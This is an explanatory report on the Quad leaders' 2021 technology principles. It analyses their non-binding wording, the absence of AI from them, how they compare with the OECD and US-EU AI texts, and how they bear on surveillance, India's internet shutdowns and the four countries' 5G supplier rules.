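# The Quad Principles on Technology Design, Development, Governance, and Use (2021)

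## The statement's origin, structure and treatment of AI

The Quad Principles on Technology Design, Development, Governance, and Use (the 2021 principles) are a joint statement by the leaders of Australia, India, Japan and the United States. Scott Morrison, Narendra Modi, Yoshihide Suga and Joe Biden issued it in Washington on 24 September 2021. The statement's 17 points fill about two pages and set out what the leaders wanted from the people who design, develop, govern and use technology.

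### The Quad and its technology working group

The Quad, officially the Quadrilateral Security Dialogue, is an informal grouping of those four countries with no treaty. Smith, in *The Quad in the Indo-Pacific*, stresses that it is not a formal alliance, and dates its members' maritime cooperation to the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004. Four-way talks began in 2007 but lapsed the next year, after Australia pulled out. The four governments revived the talks in 2017. According to the German Marshall Fund's *The Future of the Quad and the Emerging Architecture in the Indo-Pacific*, they later added meetings of heads of government, joint statements and working groups, and expanded the agenda to include vaccines, climate and technology.

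The heads of government first met as a Quad on 12 March 2021, by video. In a statement that day the Quad (2021) leaders promised three groups of experts and officials, one of them on critical and emerging technology. That phrase is the Quad's umbrella term for technologies it considers important to security and prosperity, such as AI, advanced telecommunications, semiconductors and biotechnology. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2021) on the March meeting, the Critical and Emerging Technology Working Group had five tasks, and the first was to write a statement of principles. The other four became its standing lines of work:

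- technical standards, meaning agreed specifications that let products from different makers work together or meet a common level of safety;
- 5G mobile networks, and in particular a wider choice of equipment suppliers. The Quad's favoured route was Open RAN, a way of building mobile networks from interchangeable parts, so that an operator need not rely on one supplier;
- "horizon-scanning", or monitoring future technologies, with biotechnology first;
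- supply chains for critical technologies, semiconductors above all.

The statement took a little over six months to produce. In its September fact sheet, the White House cited "months of collaboration" but did not say who drafted the text or where the four governments disagreed. The March assignment was for principles on technology "design, development, and use". By September the title also included "governance", which covers what governments themselves do.

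Much of this agenda had been proposed before the leaders met. In January 2021, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Networked*, a blueprint for Quad technology policy that the Australian National University had commissioned on behalf of Australia's foreign ministry. Its author, Martijn Rasser, wanted the four countries to secure their supply chains, promote Open RAN, run joint research programmes and make it easier for scientists to work across borders, all in line with liberal democratic values. Each of these aims has some counterpart in what the Quad announced that September. The overlap doesn't prove that officials worked from Rasser's report, since similar proposals were circulating at the time, including a British one for a "Democracy 10" that Rasser mentions.

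Rasser also proposed a shared research cloud to give AI researchers in all four countries computing power and datasets, and a standing fund for digital infrastructure in poorer countries. Rasser called for export cut-offs and joint sanctions against organisations that use technology in ways that violate democratic norms. The 2021 principles include none of these measures.

### What the text contains

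The September summit was the four leaders' first in person, and it produced three documents. The Quad's *Joint Statement by President Biden, Prime Minister Scott Morrison of Australia* (2021) is the general communiqué, which covers subjects as varied as Afghanistan and vaccines. The White House fact sheet lists projects. The third document is the principles, which the leaders hoped would "guide not only the region but the world". The Hindu pointed out in its report on the summit that none of the three mentions China by name, though the newspaper saw China's presence behind many of the outcomes.

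The Quad (2021) opened the principles with a preamble, in which the four countries affirm that democratic values and respect for human rights should shape technology. The points follow under three headings:

- "Support universal values" has four points. They cover privacy and free expression, individual dignity, discrimination, and misuse such as "authoritarian surveillance". The first also endorses a multi-stakeholder approach, in which companies, researchers and civil society take part alongside governments.
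- "Build trust, integrity, and resilience" has four more, on interoperability, supply chains and the conduct of suppliers. Developers should practise security by design, which means building protection into a product during development instead of adding it later.
- The heading on competition and international collaboration has nine: open markets, industry-led standards, data sharing, exchanges of researchers, joint research and so on.

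A closing line invites all nations to join. There is no procedure for joining, and nothing to sign.

So more than half of the points concern markets and research, which a reader of the preamble alone would probably not guess. The verbs lean the same way. Sorted by how much they ask, and of whom, the 17 points look like this:

| Main wording | Points | Whose conduct is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| "are committed to", "will continue to" | 6 | The four governments' own |
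| "support", "encourage", "recognize and affirm" | 5 | Nobody's in particular; the governments approve of something |
| "expect", "should" | 3 | Suppliers and developers, or technology users at large |
| Plain assertions, such as that supply chains "are vital" | 3 | Nobody's |

Five of the six points in the top row are under the competition heading, where the governments commit to lowering barriers to research data, easing the movement of skilled staff, and planning research together. On discrimination and misuse, they use only "should", without naming who would have to act.

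Even "are committed to" is a political promise and creates no legal duty. The U.S. government has told the UN's International Law Commission that it reserves words like "shall" and "agree" for texts that the parties mean to be legally binding. Its older guidance for negotiators also warns against using "undertake" in non-binding texts and recommends "should", "intend to" or "expect to" instead. The 2021 principles contain none of the binding words. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a text counts as an international agreement only if the parties mean to bind themselves legally, and not just politically. These are only U.S. conventions, but nothing in the wording suggests that the other three governments intended a treaty.

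The text also has no definitions (not even of "critical and emerging technology"), deadlines, reporting duties or enforcement, all of which can give a non-binding document some force. The leaders were willing to set targets elsewhere. On the same day, they promised at least a billion vaccine doses by the end of 2022, 100 graduate fellowships a year, and two or three low-emission shipping corridors by 2030. They also set a date for part of their technology work, promising a demonstration in 2022 that open 5G technology could be secure and work at scale.

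### No mention of AI

The 2021 principles do not mention artificial intelligence, algorithms, machine learning or automated decisions, and the word "data" occurs once, in the point about research. The general communiqué does not mention AI either. The fact sheet, the third summit document, does so in an item on two "contact groups", one for advanced communications and one for AI. The groups were to work on standards and on the basic research that comes before a standard.

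The leaders gave no reason for the omission. They may have wanted a single text that also covered 5G, chips and biotechnology, and left the specifics to the contact groups. If so, the principles apply to AI as one of several critical and emerging technologies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reads them this way. Its study of AI collaboration within the Quad cites them as evidence that the four countries want democratic values to shape innovation. That reading seems fair, but it leaves open how much the principles would settle about any actual AI system.

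A police force in one of the four countries might install facial recognition at a railway station. Cameras film the entrance, and software turns each face into a string of numbers and compares it with the faces on a watchlist. If the similarity score passes a threshold, an officer gets an alert. The operator chooses the threshold, and lowering it catches more wanted people but also produces more false alerts.

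In a hypothetical day, 100,000 people pass, ten of whom are on the list. If the system catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else, the officers get about 109 alerts, and roughly 100 of them are for the wrong person.

Several of the 2021 principles apply to this system. The point on privacy and free expression applies because people may avoid a protest if cameras can identify them, and the point on dignity and autonomy applies too. The point against "unfair discriminatory action" applies if the software makes more mistakes with dark-skinned faces, and the one on surveillance applies if the police use it to track critics. Under the principles, the vendor should also have built in security from the start and should be transparent and accountable.

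These principles don't specify whether 100 false alerts a day is acceptable, whether error rates must be similar across ethnic groups, whether anyone has to test the system before it goes live, or whether an officer must check a match before stopping someone. They also don't explain how someone the police stop by mistake can complain. The point on accountability covers "suppliers, vendors, and distributors" but, oddly, not the police, who choose the threshold and act on the alerts.

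The principles leave room for very different practices among the four countries. Rasser's report for CNAS compared their rules on facial recognition in early 2021. In Australia, a parliamentary committee had rejected a bill for a national face database because it did too little to protect citizens' rights. India's government was planning a nationwide system, while critics there complained of inaccurate software and a lack of regulation. Japanese companies used the technology for payments and to monitor employees, and customs officers used it at airports. The United States had no national law, and several cities and states had banned police use altogether. Rasser thought the Quad could start to close these gaps by setting minimum standards for security, accuracy and transparency. The 2021 principles set no such standards, and it is unclear whether they would have required any of the four countries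 to change course.

### The OECD and US–EU texts

The statement is better judged against what governments had agreed on AI elsewhere by 2021 than by whether it sets error thresholds, which would be unfair to expect from a two-page leaders' statement.

The main text was the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the source of the widely cited OECD AI Principles. The OECD is an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, and this was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. A group of more than 50 experts did the preparatory work in four meetings. Like the Quad's text, the recommendation is not binding. The OECD describes its recommendations as political commitments that governments are expected to do their best to carry out.

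The other text came five days after the Quad summit, on 29 September 2021, when American and European officials met in Pittsburgh for the first session of a new forum on technology and trade. The White House's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council Inaugural Joint Statement* (2021) has a separate annex on AI, in which the two sides said that regulation should be proportionate to the risks of each use and opposed "rights-violating systems of social scoring", in which a government rates its citizens by their behaviour. They also reaffirmed the OECD Recommendation and planned a joint study of AI's effects on the workforce.

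Put to all three texts, the questions from the railway station get rather different answers:

| Question | 2021 principles | OECD, 2019 | US–EU annex, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How accurate must the system be? | Nothing | It must function "appropriately"; no figure | Both sides intend to discuss tools for measuring accuracy |
| What about bias? | No unfair discrimination | Manage the risk of bias at every phase of the system's life | Both sides intend to discuss tools for assessing bias mitigation |
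| Must a human be able to decide? | Nothing specific | Yes, where appropriate to the context | Nothing specific |
| Can a person contest a result? | Nothing | Yes, with plain information about the factors and logic behind it | Nothing specific |
| Who is accountable? | Suppliers, vendors, distributors | Everyone with an active role, including those who deploy or operate the system | Nothing specific |

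No column gives a number, and the US–EU entries are mostly plans to hold talks. An official writing rules for that station could still start from the OECD column, which offers much more guidance than the Quad column. The OECD entries call for keeping records of the data and decisions, managing risk at each phase, ensuring a person can step in, and explaining the result to whoever it harms.

The Quad governments also had agreed language to draw on. Australia, Japan and the United States belong to the OECD. India does not, but at the Osaka summit in June 2019 the G20's leaders, including Modi, welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's Recommendation. A sentence referring to either text would have brought most of the missing detail into the 2021 principles.

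The Quad's general wording has the advantage of not going out of date quickly. The OECD had to rewrite its definition of an "AI system" in 2023, partly to make clear that it covered systems that generate content. In 2024 it added that people should be able to override or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. But being revised is also a strength of the OECD text. The 2019 version required a committee to report after five years on how governments were applying it, and that report led to the 2024 changes. Nobody was responsible for reviewing the Quad's 2021 principles.

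The principles did not receive an official AI label until 9 July 2025, when a national contact point added them to the OECD's database of AI policies. The entry, OECD's *Quad Principles on Technology Design, Development, Governance, and Use* (2025), classifies them as a framework "for trustworthy AI", lists the White House as the responsible organisation, and gives their status as "Inactive – initiative complete".

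## Democratic values and human rights

The four points under "Support universal values" are the closest the 2021 principles come to a human rights text. The Quad leaders gave them little more than 100 words and no definitions, so a lot depends on the exact wording.

### The four points

The governments commit to developing technology through a multi-stakeholder approach that fits universal values, and they give free expression and privacy as examples. Taken literally, this covers how technology is developed but not how a government later uses it, so it would not apply to a ministry that orders phone companies to cut off mobile data. The preamble also covers how technology is "governed, and used", but there the leaders only affirm a general view.

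The second point supports the "autonomy, agency, and dignity of individuals". Roughly, autonomy means making one's own choices, agency means being able to act on them, and dignity means being treated as a person rather than an entry in a file. These can conflict. A biometric identity scheme such as India's Aadhaar can increase the agency of people without papers by letting them open a bank account. But if pensions or food rations depend on the scheme, people have little real choice about giving their fingerprints. The leaders do not rank the three values, so each government can decide how to weigh them.

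The Quad leaders want a process that "neither involves nor results in" unfair discriminatory action, which covers outcomes as well as intentions. A bank's lending software might not use applicants' ethnicity and still reject one group far more often, because it uses postcodes that correlate with ethnicity. Lenders routinely distinguish between good and bad risks, so the bank would argue that its refusals are not "unfair" because they follow real differences in repayment, and the principles include no test for settling that argument.

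The last point opposes the misuse of technology for "authoritarian surveillance and oppression", for terrorism, and for spreading disinformation. Disinformation usually means deliberate falsehoods, so somebody has to decide which claims are false and whether they were made deliberately. A government could cite this point when ordering a platform to delete posts about a riot, and the people who wrote them could object under the point on free expression.

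### Two readings of "authoritarian surveillance"

All four governments carry out surveillance, so they were unlikely to condemn all of it. They needed a word to distinguish the surveillance they object to from that of their own police and intelligence services. "Authoritarian" can make this distinction in two ways.

The word "authoritarian" may describe either conduct or a regime. If it describes conduct, surveillance is authoritarian because of how it works, regardless of who runs it. For example, it might cover everybody instead of suspects, no court might supervise it, or officials might use it against critics. If the word describes a regime, surveillance is authoritarian when an authoritarian government carries it out.

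Suppose the police at the railway station in the earlier example use their cameras to list people travelling to opposition rallies. On the conduct reading, this is as wrong in Delhi or Chicago as in Beijing, and the four governments have set a standard for themselves. Applying that standard would require a list of the features that make surveillance authoritarian, which the leaders did not supply. On the regime reading, the phrase does not cover police in a democracy, whatever they do with the list of travellers, and the point becomes a comment on other countries. This reading is easier to apply unless people disagree about whether a particular government is still democratic.

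The surrounding words suggest that "authoritarian" describes conduct rather than a type of government. The sentence also lists terrorism and disinformation, which are wrong whoever is responsible. "Such as" leaves the list of malicious activities open, so it could include abusive surveillance by a democracy even if that isn't called "authoritarian". And if "authoritarian" also qualifies "oppression", taking it to mean a type of government would absurdly imply that the leaders had nothing against oppression by democracies. On the other hand, the preamble grounds the whole text in "shared democratic values". The leaders could also have written "arbitrary or unlawful", the usual phrase in human rights law for violations of privacy, but they chose a word that people mostly use to classify governments.

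At the time, it probably seemed obvious that the principles' mention of surveillance and oppression was aimed at regimes such as China's. In October 2021, Gitanjali Sinha Roy, a scholar of Indian and Japanese foreign policy, wrote for the think tank CESCUBE that it was "a direct hit" at the way China watches its citizens. Sinha Roy inferred this from the wording, without an inside account of the drafting. The Reuters reporters Holland, Brunnstrom and colleagues (2021) had a similar impression of the whole summit, writing that Beijing was "clearly top of mind".

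China has its own wording on surveillance, with a different gap. In 2020 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs proposed a Global Initiative on Data Security, which opposes the use of technology for "mass surveillance against other States". Spying on foreigners is covered, but the phrase does not reach what a state does to its own population. The three approaches give different answers in simple cases:

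| Practice | Conduct reading | Regime reading | China's 2020 phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police in a Quad country track who attends protests | Wrong | Not covered | Not covered |
| Police in China do the same | Wrong | Wrong | Not covered |
| A Quad country's intelligence service collects foreigners' messages in bulk | Depends on the safeguards | Not covered | Wrong |

Only the conduct reading applies the principles to how a Quad government treats its own citizens. It is also the only reading that makes sense if the values are universal, as claimed in the heading.

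### China's stated position and its response

The wording of the four points alone does not set the Quad apart from Beijing. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, supports personal privacy, opposes disinformation, and warns against misuse by terrorists. It counts democracy and freedom among "humanity's common values". It is more specific than the Quad's text on discrimination, naming ethnicity, belief, nationality and gender as grounds and applying the rule to data collection and algorithm design as well as to finished products.

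Unlike the Quad principles, the Chinese initiative does not mention free expression, surveillance or "human rights" by name. It emphasizes national sovereignty and opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or to intervene in other countries' "social systems and social order". For example, exiles who use AI to translate criticism of their government and spread it back home would be exercising free expression under the Quad principles, but under the Chinese initiative their government could accuse them, or the country that hosts them, of interference.

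The two sides also use the term "multi-stakeholder" differently. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls for an "inclusive multi-stakeholder governance model", in which companies and think tanks hold dialogues and exchange practices. But the plan makes the United Nations, a body of governments, the main channel for global rules, and requires respect for national sovereignty. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, had earlier described China as preferring rule-making among national governments.

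China's latest statements take the same position. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that humanity's common values must shape the values of AI, and that AI should not erode the cultures of different countries. He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint that could apply to Western limits on Chinese technology, including the exclusion of Chinese vendors from mobile networks. An action plan on AI ethics released the same day calls for countries to act "in light of their national conditions", according to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026). In *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement*, Yao (2026) praised the conference chair's statement for respecting different social systems, and argued that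 good global governance doesn't require every country to copy one model.

The disagreement is therefore over who may judge whether a government respects human rights. Beijing accepts a list of common values but wants each state to apply them in its own way, whereas the Quad leaders called human rights universal, which implies that outsiders can hold a government to them. The Indian scholar Constantino Xavier is more critical of China in *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order*, a 2026 brief for the Council on Foreign Relations. He argues that Beijing is promoting rules that put state sovereignty above individual rights, and models of governance built on surveillance and political control. The Chinese documents support his claim about sovereignty, but they hardly discuss surveillance, so they are not evidence for or against his claim about it.

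China immediately responded in 2021 by attacking the Quad itself. On the day of the summit, Holland and colleagues reported, foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian said that a "closed, exclusive clique" aimed at other countries was "doomed to fail". Three days later, answering a question from a Russian news agency, Zhao's colleague Hua Chunying accused the four countries of playing up a "China threat" and driving a wedge between China and its neighbours. Hua said that most of the world accepts an order centred on the United Nations and rejects one that a few countries define for everyone else. Neither spokesperson mentioned the technology principles in these remarks.

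Asked about Joe Biden's planned Summit for Democracy, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Hua Chunying proposed judging a democracy by whether it meets people's needs and brings them "tangible benefits" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Hua Chunying's Regular Press Conference on September 27, 2021*). The Quad's first point also includes "tangible benefits for society", but adds free expression and privacy as conditions. By Hua's measure, a government that delivered prosperity while censoring its critics could still count as democratic.

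China has continued to complain about cliques. Its 2023 initiative opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI. After the Quad summit of September 2024, China Daily (2024) quoted another spokesperson, Lin Jian, calling the group a tool for containing China. Beijing also now offers its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, founded in Shanghai in July 2026. Unlike the 2021 principles, it has a formal agreement for governments to sign.

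### India and internet shutdowns

India's internet shutdowns complicate the claim that the Quad's four members share democratic values. In a shutdown, officials order network operators to suspend service or block a platform, sometimes in one district and sometimes across a much larger area. People lose access to messaging and news, and often the means to pay for things.

The digital rights group Access Now and the #KeepItOn coalition publish a yearly count of internet shutdowns. Access Now's *One region, half the world's shutdowns* (2026) reports 65 in India in 2025, second only to Myanmar's 95 and about a fifth of the 313 that the coalition found worldwide. Many of India's shutdowns came during protests, religious events or politically sensitive moments, often with little explanation. Vision IAS's *India recorded 65 internet shutdowns in 2025, highest among democracies* (2026) reports that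 India's total was its lowest since 2017. Neither Australia nor Japan is on Access Now's list for the region.

Shutdown counts are good evidence that Indian authorities routinely shut down the internet, but they are a poor way to rank countries by freedom. China had only two shutdowns in 2025, yet its internet is no freer than India's. It filters foreign sites and domestic posts all year, so it has less need for shutdowns. The counts also give a brief local shutdown the same weight as a long one across a whole region.

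It is unclear whether the shutdowns breach the 2021 principles. The point on free expression is about developing technology, and an official could cite the point on disinformation to defend a shutdown as a way to stop dangerous rumours. The second point provides a better argument against shutdowns because it covers the governance and use of technology, and people who can't communicate have lost a good deal of agency. Access Now goes further and calls shutdowns "fundamentally incompatible with democracy".

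Three months earlier, at the G7 summit in June 2021, the four governments had been more direct. They all joined a statement that named "politically motivated internet shutdowns" as a threat to freedom and democracy. Neeti Biyani, writing for Project Syndicate, concluded that by this definition India could no longer count as a model of democratic values. But "politically motivated", rather like "authoritarian", is open to interpretation, so a government can sign the statement and maintain that its own shutdowns are about public order.

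India did not join the Declaration for the Future of the Internet, a political commitment to an open internet and to human rights online that the United States and 60 partners launched in April 2022. The White House's *United States and 60 Global Partners Launch Declaration for the Future* (2022) lists Australia and Japan among the endorsers, but not India. According to *China, India, Russia missing from future of internet pledge* (2022), the signatories agreed to refrain from government-led internet shutdowns. That promise would have been uncomfortable for New Delhi, though this doesn't prove that shutdowns were the reason India stayed out. South China Morning Post's *US joins 55 nations to set rules on future of the internet* notes that Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa were also absent. An American official quoted in The Sentinel's *Why India, Russia, China gave the Future of Internet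 Declaration a miss* still hoped that India would sign.

Xavier argues that none of this puts India in the same category as China. Xavier says shutdowns directly contradict the open internet that India promotes abroad, but that India's technology governance remains "categorically democratic" because of the rule of law, parliamentary debate, and the role of civil society and companies in making policy.

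The main evidence is the history of Indian privacy law. In 2017 the Supreme Court declared privacy a fundamental right, against the government's wishes, and the ruling limited how officials could design Aadhaar. Parliament passed a data protection act in 2023, after nearly six years in which opposition parties, industry and civil society resisted more restrictive drafts. Xavier reports that Indian civil servants looked to Washington and Brussels for models of privacy law rather than to Beijing or Moscow. This claim is based on confidential conversations with officials, so outsiders can't check it.

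Xavier finds three tensions in India's record. The first is the temptation of government overreach, which includes shutdowns and platform rules that have favoured government access to data, and the interests of well-connected firms, over privacy. Second, India is sceptical of UN-centred rule-making and has sometimes sided with China and Russia in talks on cybercrime and internet governance. Third, it has a long habit of strategic autonomy. It rejects outside criticism of its democracy, and it belongs to the Quad as well as to BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which both include China. Xavier thinks India could lead a democratic camp, stay non-aligned, or drift towards state-led control, and that for now its default is firmly democratic.

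This is a fair defence of how India makes its rules, but a weaker defence of what they allow, because an elected parliament and independent courts can still leave officials with wide powers to cut off communications. The two readings of "authoritarian" therefore lead to different conclusions. On Xavier's verdict, the word doesn't apply to India if it describes regimes. But if it describes conduct, a democratic process doesn't excuse a practice that silences protesters, and India's courts and campaigners are the means of stopping it.

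### The United States since January 2025

The difficulty with the United States is that its government has changed its position on some of the values. Outside the four points, the 2021 principles have two passages on diversity. Under the trust heading, the leaders welcome innovators who are "diverse in their gender, race, and ethnicity". Under the competition heading, they commit to shared research plans that "promote workforce diversity and education".

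On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to end their diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. The next day he required federal contractors and grant recipients to certify that they ran no such programmes in breach of anti-discrimination law. In April he told agencies to move away from "disparate impact", the legal doctrine that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them. In July he extended the policy to AI, ordering agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of ideological neutrality. The order gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma to avoid.

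Some of this is compatible with the 2021 text. The Trump administration argues that preferences based on race or sex are themselves unfair discrimination, and the word "unfair" leaves room for that view. Welcoming diverse innovators also doesn't require giving them preference. The commitment to promote workforce diversity is much harder to reconcile with the new policy, as is the opposition to technology that "results in" unfair discrimination, given the order on disparate impact. In the lending example, the 2021 wording gives a regulator reason to look at who gets turned down, while the order discourages a case based on those results alone. Because the principles can't be enforced, the United States could change course without withdrawing from anything.

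The Wire's *India, Asia Pacific and the Surge of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* lists the United States among seven countries where Access Now's coalition first recorded a shutdown in 2025, though this is hardly comparable to India's 65 shutdowns.

Xavier is more worried about American policy abroad, and argues that Washington has retreated from multilateral frameworks and signalled less commitment to democratic norms. Xavier also doubts that Trump wants to invest in democratic coalitions such as the Quad. The brief doesn't list specific examples of the retreat, so this is more a broad judgement than a documented finding. Trump still refers to shared values, and spoke in Manila in November 2026 of "nations that share our values and our common interests", according to *Trump pushes AI with Quad leaders amid China rivalry* (2026).

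Xavier thinks the American retreat matters most for its effect on India. The United States used to give India money, expertise and political backing for democratic technology rules. Without that support, Indian officials have to ask whether promoting such norms is worthwhile or a strategic liability, and Xavier expects them to be cautious. Australia and Japan remain committed partners, but Xavier thinks neither has the size or the ambition to anchor a new coalition.

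## Trusted suppliers, open markets and technical standards

The other 13 points are mostly about who makes technology, who may sell it and who writes its specifications. Commentators at the time read them as a response to Chinese companies, especially Huawei and ZTE, which make mobile network equipment.

### What makes a supplier trustworthy

The Quad leaders expect suppliers to produce secure systems and to be "trustworthy, transparent, and accountable in their practices". For a company making mobile base stations, security by design could mean giving each unit its own password, making it reject software updates without a valid signature, and looking for flaws before the first sale.

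Trust in a supplier can depend on its product, its conduct or its home government. Engineers can test the product. Conduct, including whether the company admits to flaws and is open about who owns it, takes longer to judge. The home government is a concern because it could order the company to spy on its customers or switch off their service. A clean product and a good record don't rule this out, since the order could come later.

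The 2021 text uses "trustworthy" to describe suppliers' practices, so the word most naturally refers to conduct, but commentators took Chinese suppliers to be the target. The Register's *'Quad' group seeks to set security standards for global tech industry* described the accompanying 5G plan as a way for everyone to get 5G that China hasn't built. Synergia Foundation's *A Flag-bearer in Tech?* (2021) called the summit's language on 5G a "thinly veiled attempt" to loosen the grip of Huawei and ZTE. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, also links the supplier wording to the four countries' efforts to secure their telecoms networks. According to Bharat Express, the Indian government believes that Beijing could force firms subject to its laws to give information to its security services. The companies deny this.

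The same worry could apply to Australia, a Quad member. In December 2018, it passed a law that lets officials require technology companies, without a judge's approval, to help investigators get access to encrypted messages. Officials may not demand a "systemic weakness", and police still need a warrant for the messages themselves. But a foreign network operator could still reasonably ask how independent an Australian supplier is from its own government.

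### Huawei, ZTE and the four countries' 5G rules

India had acted against Chinese suppliers before the leaders issued their statement. The Hindu reported that in May 2021 India's Department of Telecommunications let several operators run 5G trials but left out Huawei and ZTE, which had hoped to take part. China expressed "concern and regret".

India's 5G trials left out Chinese vendors without a formal ban. According to the ministry's statement, carried by Free Press Journal, the operators themselves had chosen the technology partners approved for the trials: Ericsson, Nokia, Samsung and C-DOT, an Indian state research centre. But The Tatva's *5G technology and spectrum trials to start in India* adds that two of the operators, Bharti Airtel and Vodafone Idea, had first proposed trials with Huawei and later reapplied without Chinese vendors. An earlier Financial Times report, carried by BusinessDay,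 helps explain the change. It found no written ban, but industry executives and officials said that key ministries had clearly told operators to avoid Chinese equipment, so the operators probably had no real choice.

India regulates telecom suppliers through a licence condition. The Department of Telecommunications (2021) wrote to operators telling them to connect only "Trusted Products" from 15 June 2021. The National Cyber Security Coordinator decides which products qualify, and operators need the coordinator's permission to use any others when upgrading existing networks. ThePrint presented the scheme as India setting standards instead of issuing bans, but the list of trusted vendors was not yet public, so outsiders could not see what the standard was.

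*India's DoT scrutinizes Chinese gear in national 5G networks* (RCR Wireless News) reports that Huawei and ZTE have not received certification. Their equipment remains in older Indian networks, however, and operators may still service it. That could change. In September 2026, *India weighs rip-and-replace of legacy Chinese telecoms equipment* (Tomás, 2026) reported that the Department of Telecommunications (DoT) was asking operators how much Chinese equipment they had. The Home Ministry had requested this information and also wanted estimates of the replacement cost, according to Free Press Journal's *India Mulls Replacing Legacy Chinese Telecom Equipment*.

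Three years before the Quad statement, the Australian government warned mobile operators that they might fail in their legal duty to protect their networks if they used vendors "likely to be subject to extrajudicial directions from a foreign government" (Morrison and Fifield, 2018, *Government Provides 5G Security Guidance to Australian Carriers*). It explained that older mobile networks kept sensitive functions, such as authentication and billing, in a protected core, so an operator could buy radio equipment for the edge of the network from a less trusted vendor. In 5G these functions move towards the edge, and the government had found no combination of technical controls that sufficiently reduced the risk.

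The Australian guidance names no company, but Huawei announced that the government had barred it and ZTE from supplying 5G technology, as AOL's *Australia bans Huawei from 5G network over security concerns* (2018) reported. The Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (2025) still says there is no list of vendors or countries. It also concedes that some exposure to foreign directions may be unavoidable because so few companies make certain components.

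Japan began with an agreement on its own ministries' IT purchases. Under the Government of Japan's *IT 調達に係る国の物品等又は役務の調達方針及び調達手続に関する申合せ* (2018), ministries were to judge bids for sensitive systems on more than price from April 2019, and to seek advice on supply-chain risks. Jung (2018) reported that this effectively excluded Huawei and ZTE from public contracts. Yoshihide Suga, then the government's chief spokesman, said it was crucial not to buy equipment with "malicious functions", but did not name the companies. Suga and Morrison, who had announced the Australian guidance, later issued the 2021 principles as prime ministers.

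Screening of private operators in Japan began later, in May 2024. Since then, designated companies in telecommunications and other essential sectors have had to submit plans for critical equipment to the government before installing it. The Cabinet Office's *System for Ensuring Stable Provision of Specified Essential Infrastructure Services* (2025) lists what officials ask about: tests for malicious code, the supplier's larger shareholders, its directors' nationalities, the location of its factory, and any foreign government that accounts for at least a quarter of its sales. Screening normally takes 30 days but can last four months, and the minister can order changes.

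The United States explicitly targets Chinese technology in its restrictions. In the defence authorisation act of August 2018, Congress barred federal agencies from buying Huawei and ZTE equipment. Bharat Express reports that in November 2022 the Federal Communications Commission expanded a ban on the sale and import of Chinese technology.

| Country | Main measures | Whom they bind | Huawei and ZTE named? | What decides the matter |
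|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Guidance of 2018, explained further in 2025 | Network operators | No | Whether a foreign government could direct the vendor |
| India | Licence condition from June 2021 | Network operators | No | The coordinator's approval |
| Japan | Purchasing agreement of 2018; screening from 2024 | Ministries; designated infrastructure companies | No | Product security, ownership, management and foreign-government sales |
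| United States | Purchasing law of 2018; FCC rules of 2022 | Federal agencies; equipment sellers | Yes | Mainly the company's identity |

In practice, a vendor's home government matters far more than the 2021 wording suggests. A Chinese vendor could meet every expectation in the statement by selling secure equipment, disclosing its owners and answering for its mistakes, and still fail the Australian test.

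### Theft and forced transfer

The leaders call the "illicit transfer or theft of technology" a "common challenge" that "should be addressed", but they don't say who is responsible for it. China had often been accused of it. In 2018 the U.S. Trade Representative accused China of supporting cyber intrusions to steal trade secrets, and of using joint-venture rules and licensing to press foreign companies into handing over technology. China rejected the accusations.

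Pressuring a company to hand over technology is harder to classify than stealing its files, because a company that gives up its designs in return for market access has, at least formally, agreed to do so. Whether such a transfer is "illicit" depends on which country's law applies, and the host country's own law may allow it.

India made a similar bargain with the Chinese company ZTE while building its 3G networks. It relaxed an eight-month ban on imported equipment after ZTE agreed to hand over source code. ZTE also accepted inspections and large penalties for security breaches, according to two unnamed executives quoted in *India Admits Chinese Telecom Gear on Tough Terms*. India wanted the code for security reasons, whereas critics usually allege that China's demands have a commercial motive. But a supplier can't easily tell what a government will do with its code. The Quad's expectation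 that suppliers be transparent could even justify such a demand, and the statement gives no guidance on distinguishing legitimate inspection from forced transfer.

### Open markets and like-minded partners

The leaders want "resilient, diverse, and secure" supply chains, and close cooperation on them with "allies and partners who share our values". The concern was that Beijing could exploit dependence on China in a dispute. The leaders also support a "fair and open marketplace" in which "the best technical solutions succeed". These aims conflict when the best or cheapest product comes from a country that isn't a partner. Airtel and Vodafone Idea, for example, presumably had commercial reasons for proposing Huawei first.

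In *The Fall and Rise of Techno-Globalism*, a 2021 essay for Foreign Affairs, Webster and Sherman saw the Quad statement as part of a retreat from openness. They wrote that the summit's statements left out the word "global", which all four governments had once used almost automatically when discussing the internet. This is literally wrong, since the principles use the word twice, once in the point on theft. But the observation has some merit, because the leaders don't use "global" to describe the "open, accessible, and secure technology ecosystem" they promise.

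Webster and Sherman argue that dividing the internet's infrastructure between political blocs would mean duplicating very complex supply chains, which would be very expensive and produce a lot of carbon emissions. Attacks would still cross the divide, and rivals who depended less on each other would have less reason not to cripple each other's infrastructure. Webster and Sherman would restrict a few sensitive areas and keep the rest open, including to students and researchers with links to China.

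This is a good argument against a complete split, but a weaker one against keeping two vendors out of 5G. India's 5G networks use radio equipment from Nokia and Ericsson and still connect to the same internet as China's. Dependence can also encourage an attack if one side supplies equipment that gives it access to the other's networks. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) argued that decoupling from China in the short term was neither feasible nor desirable, but that the Quad could and should reduce its overdependence.

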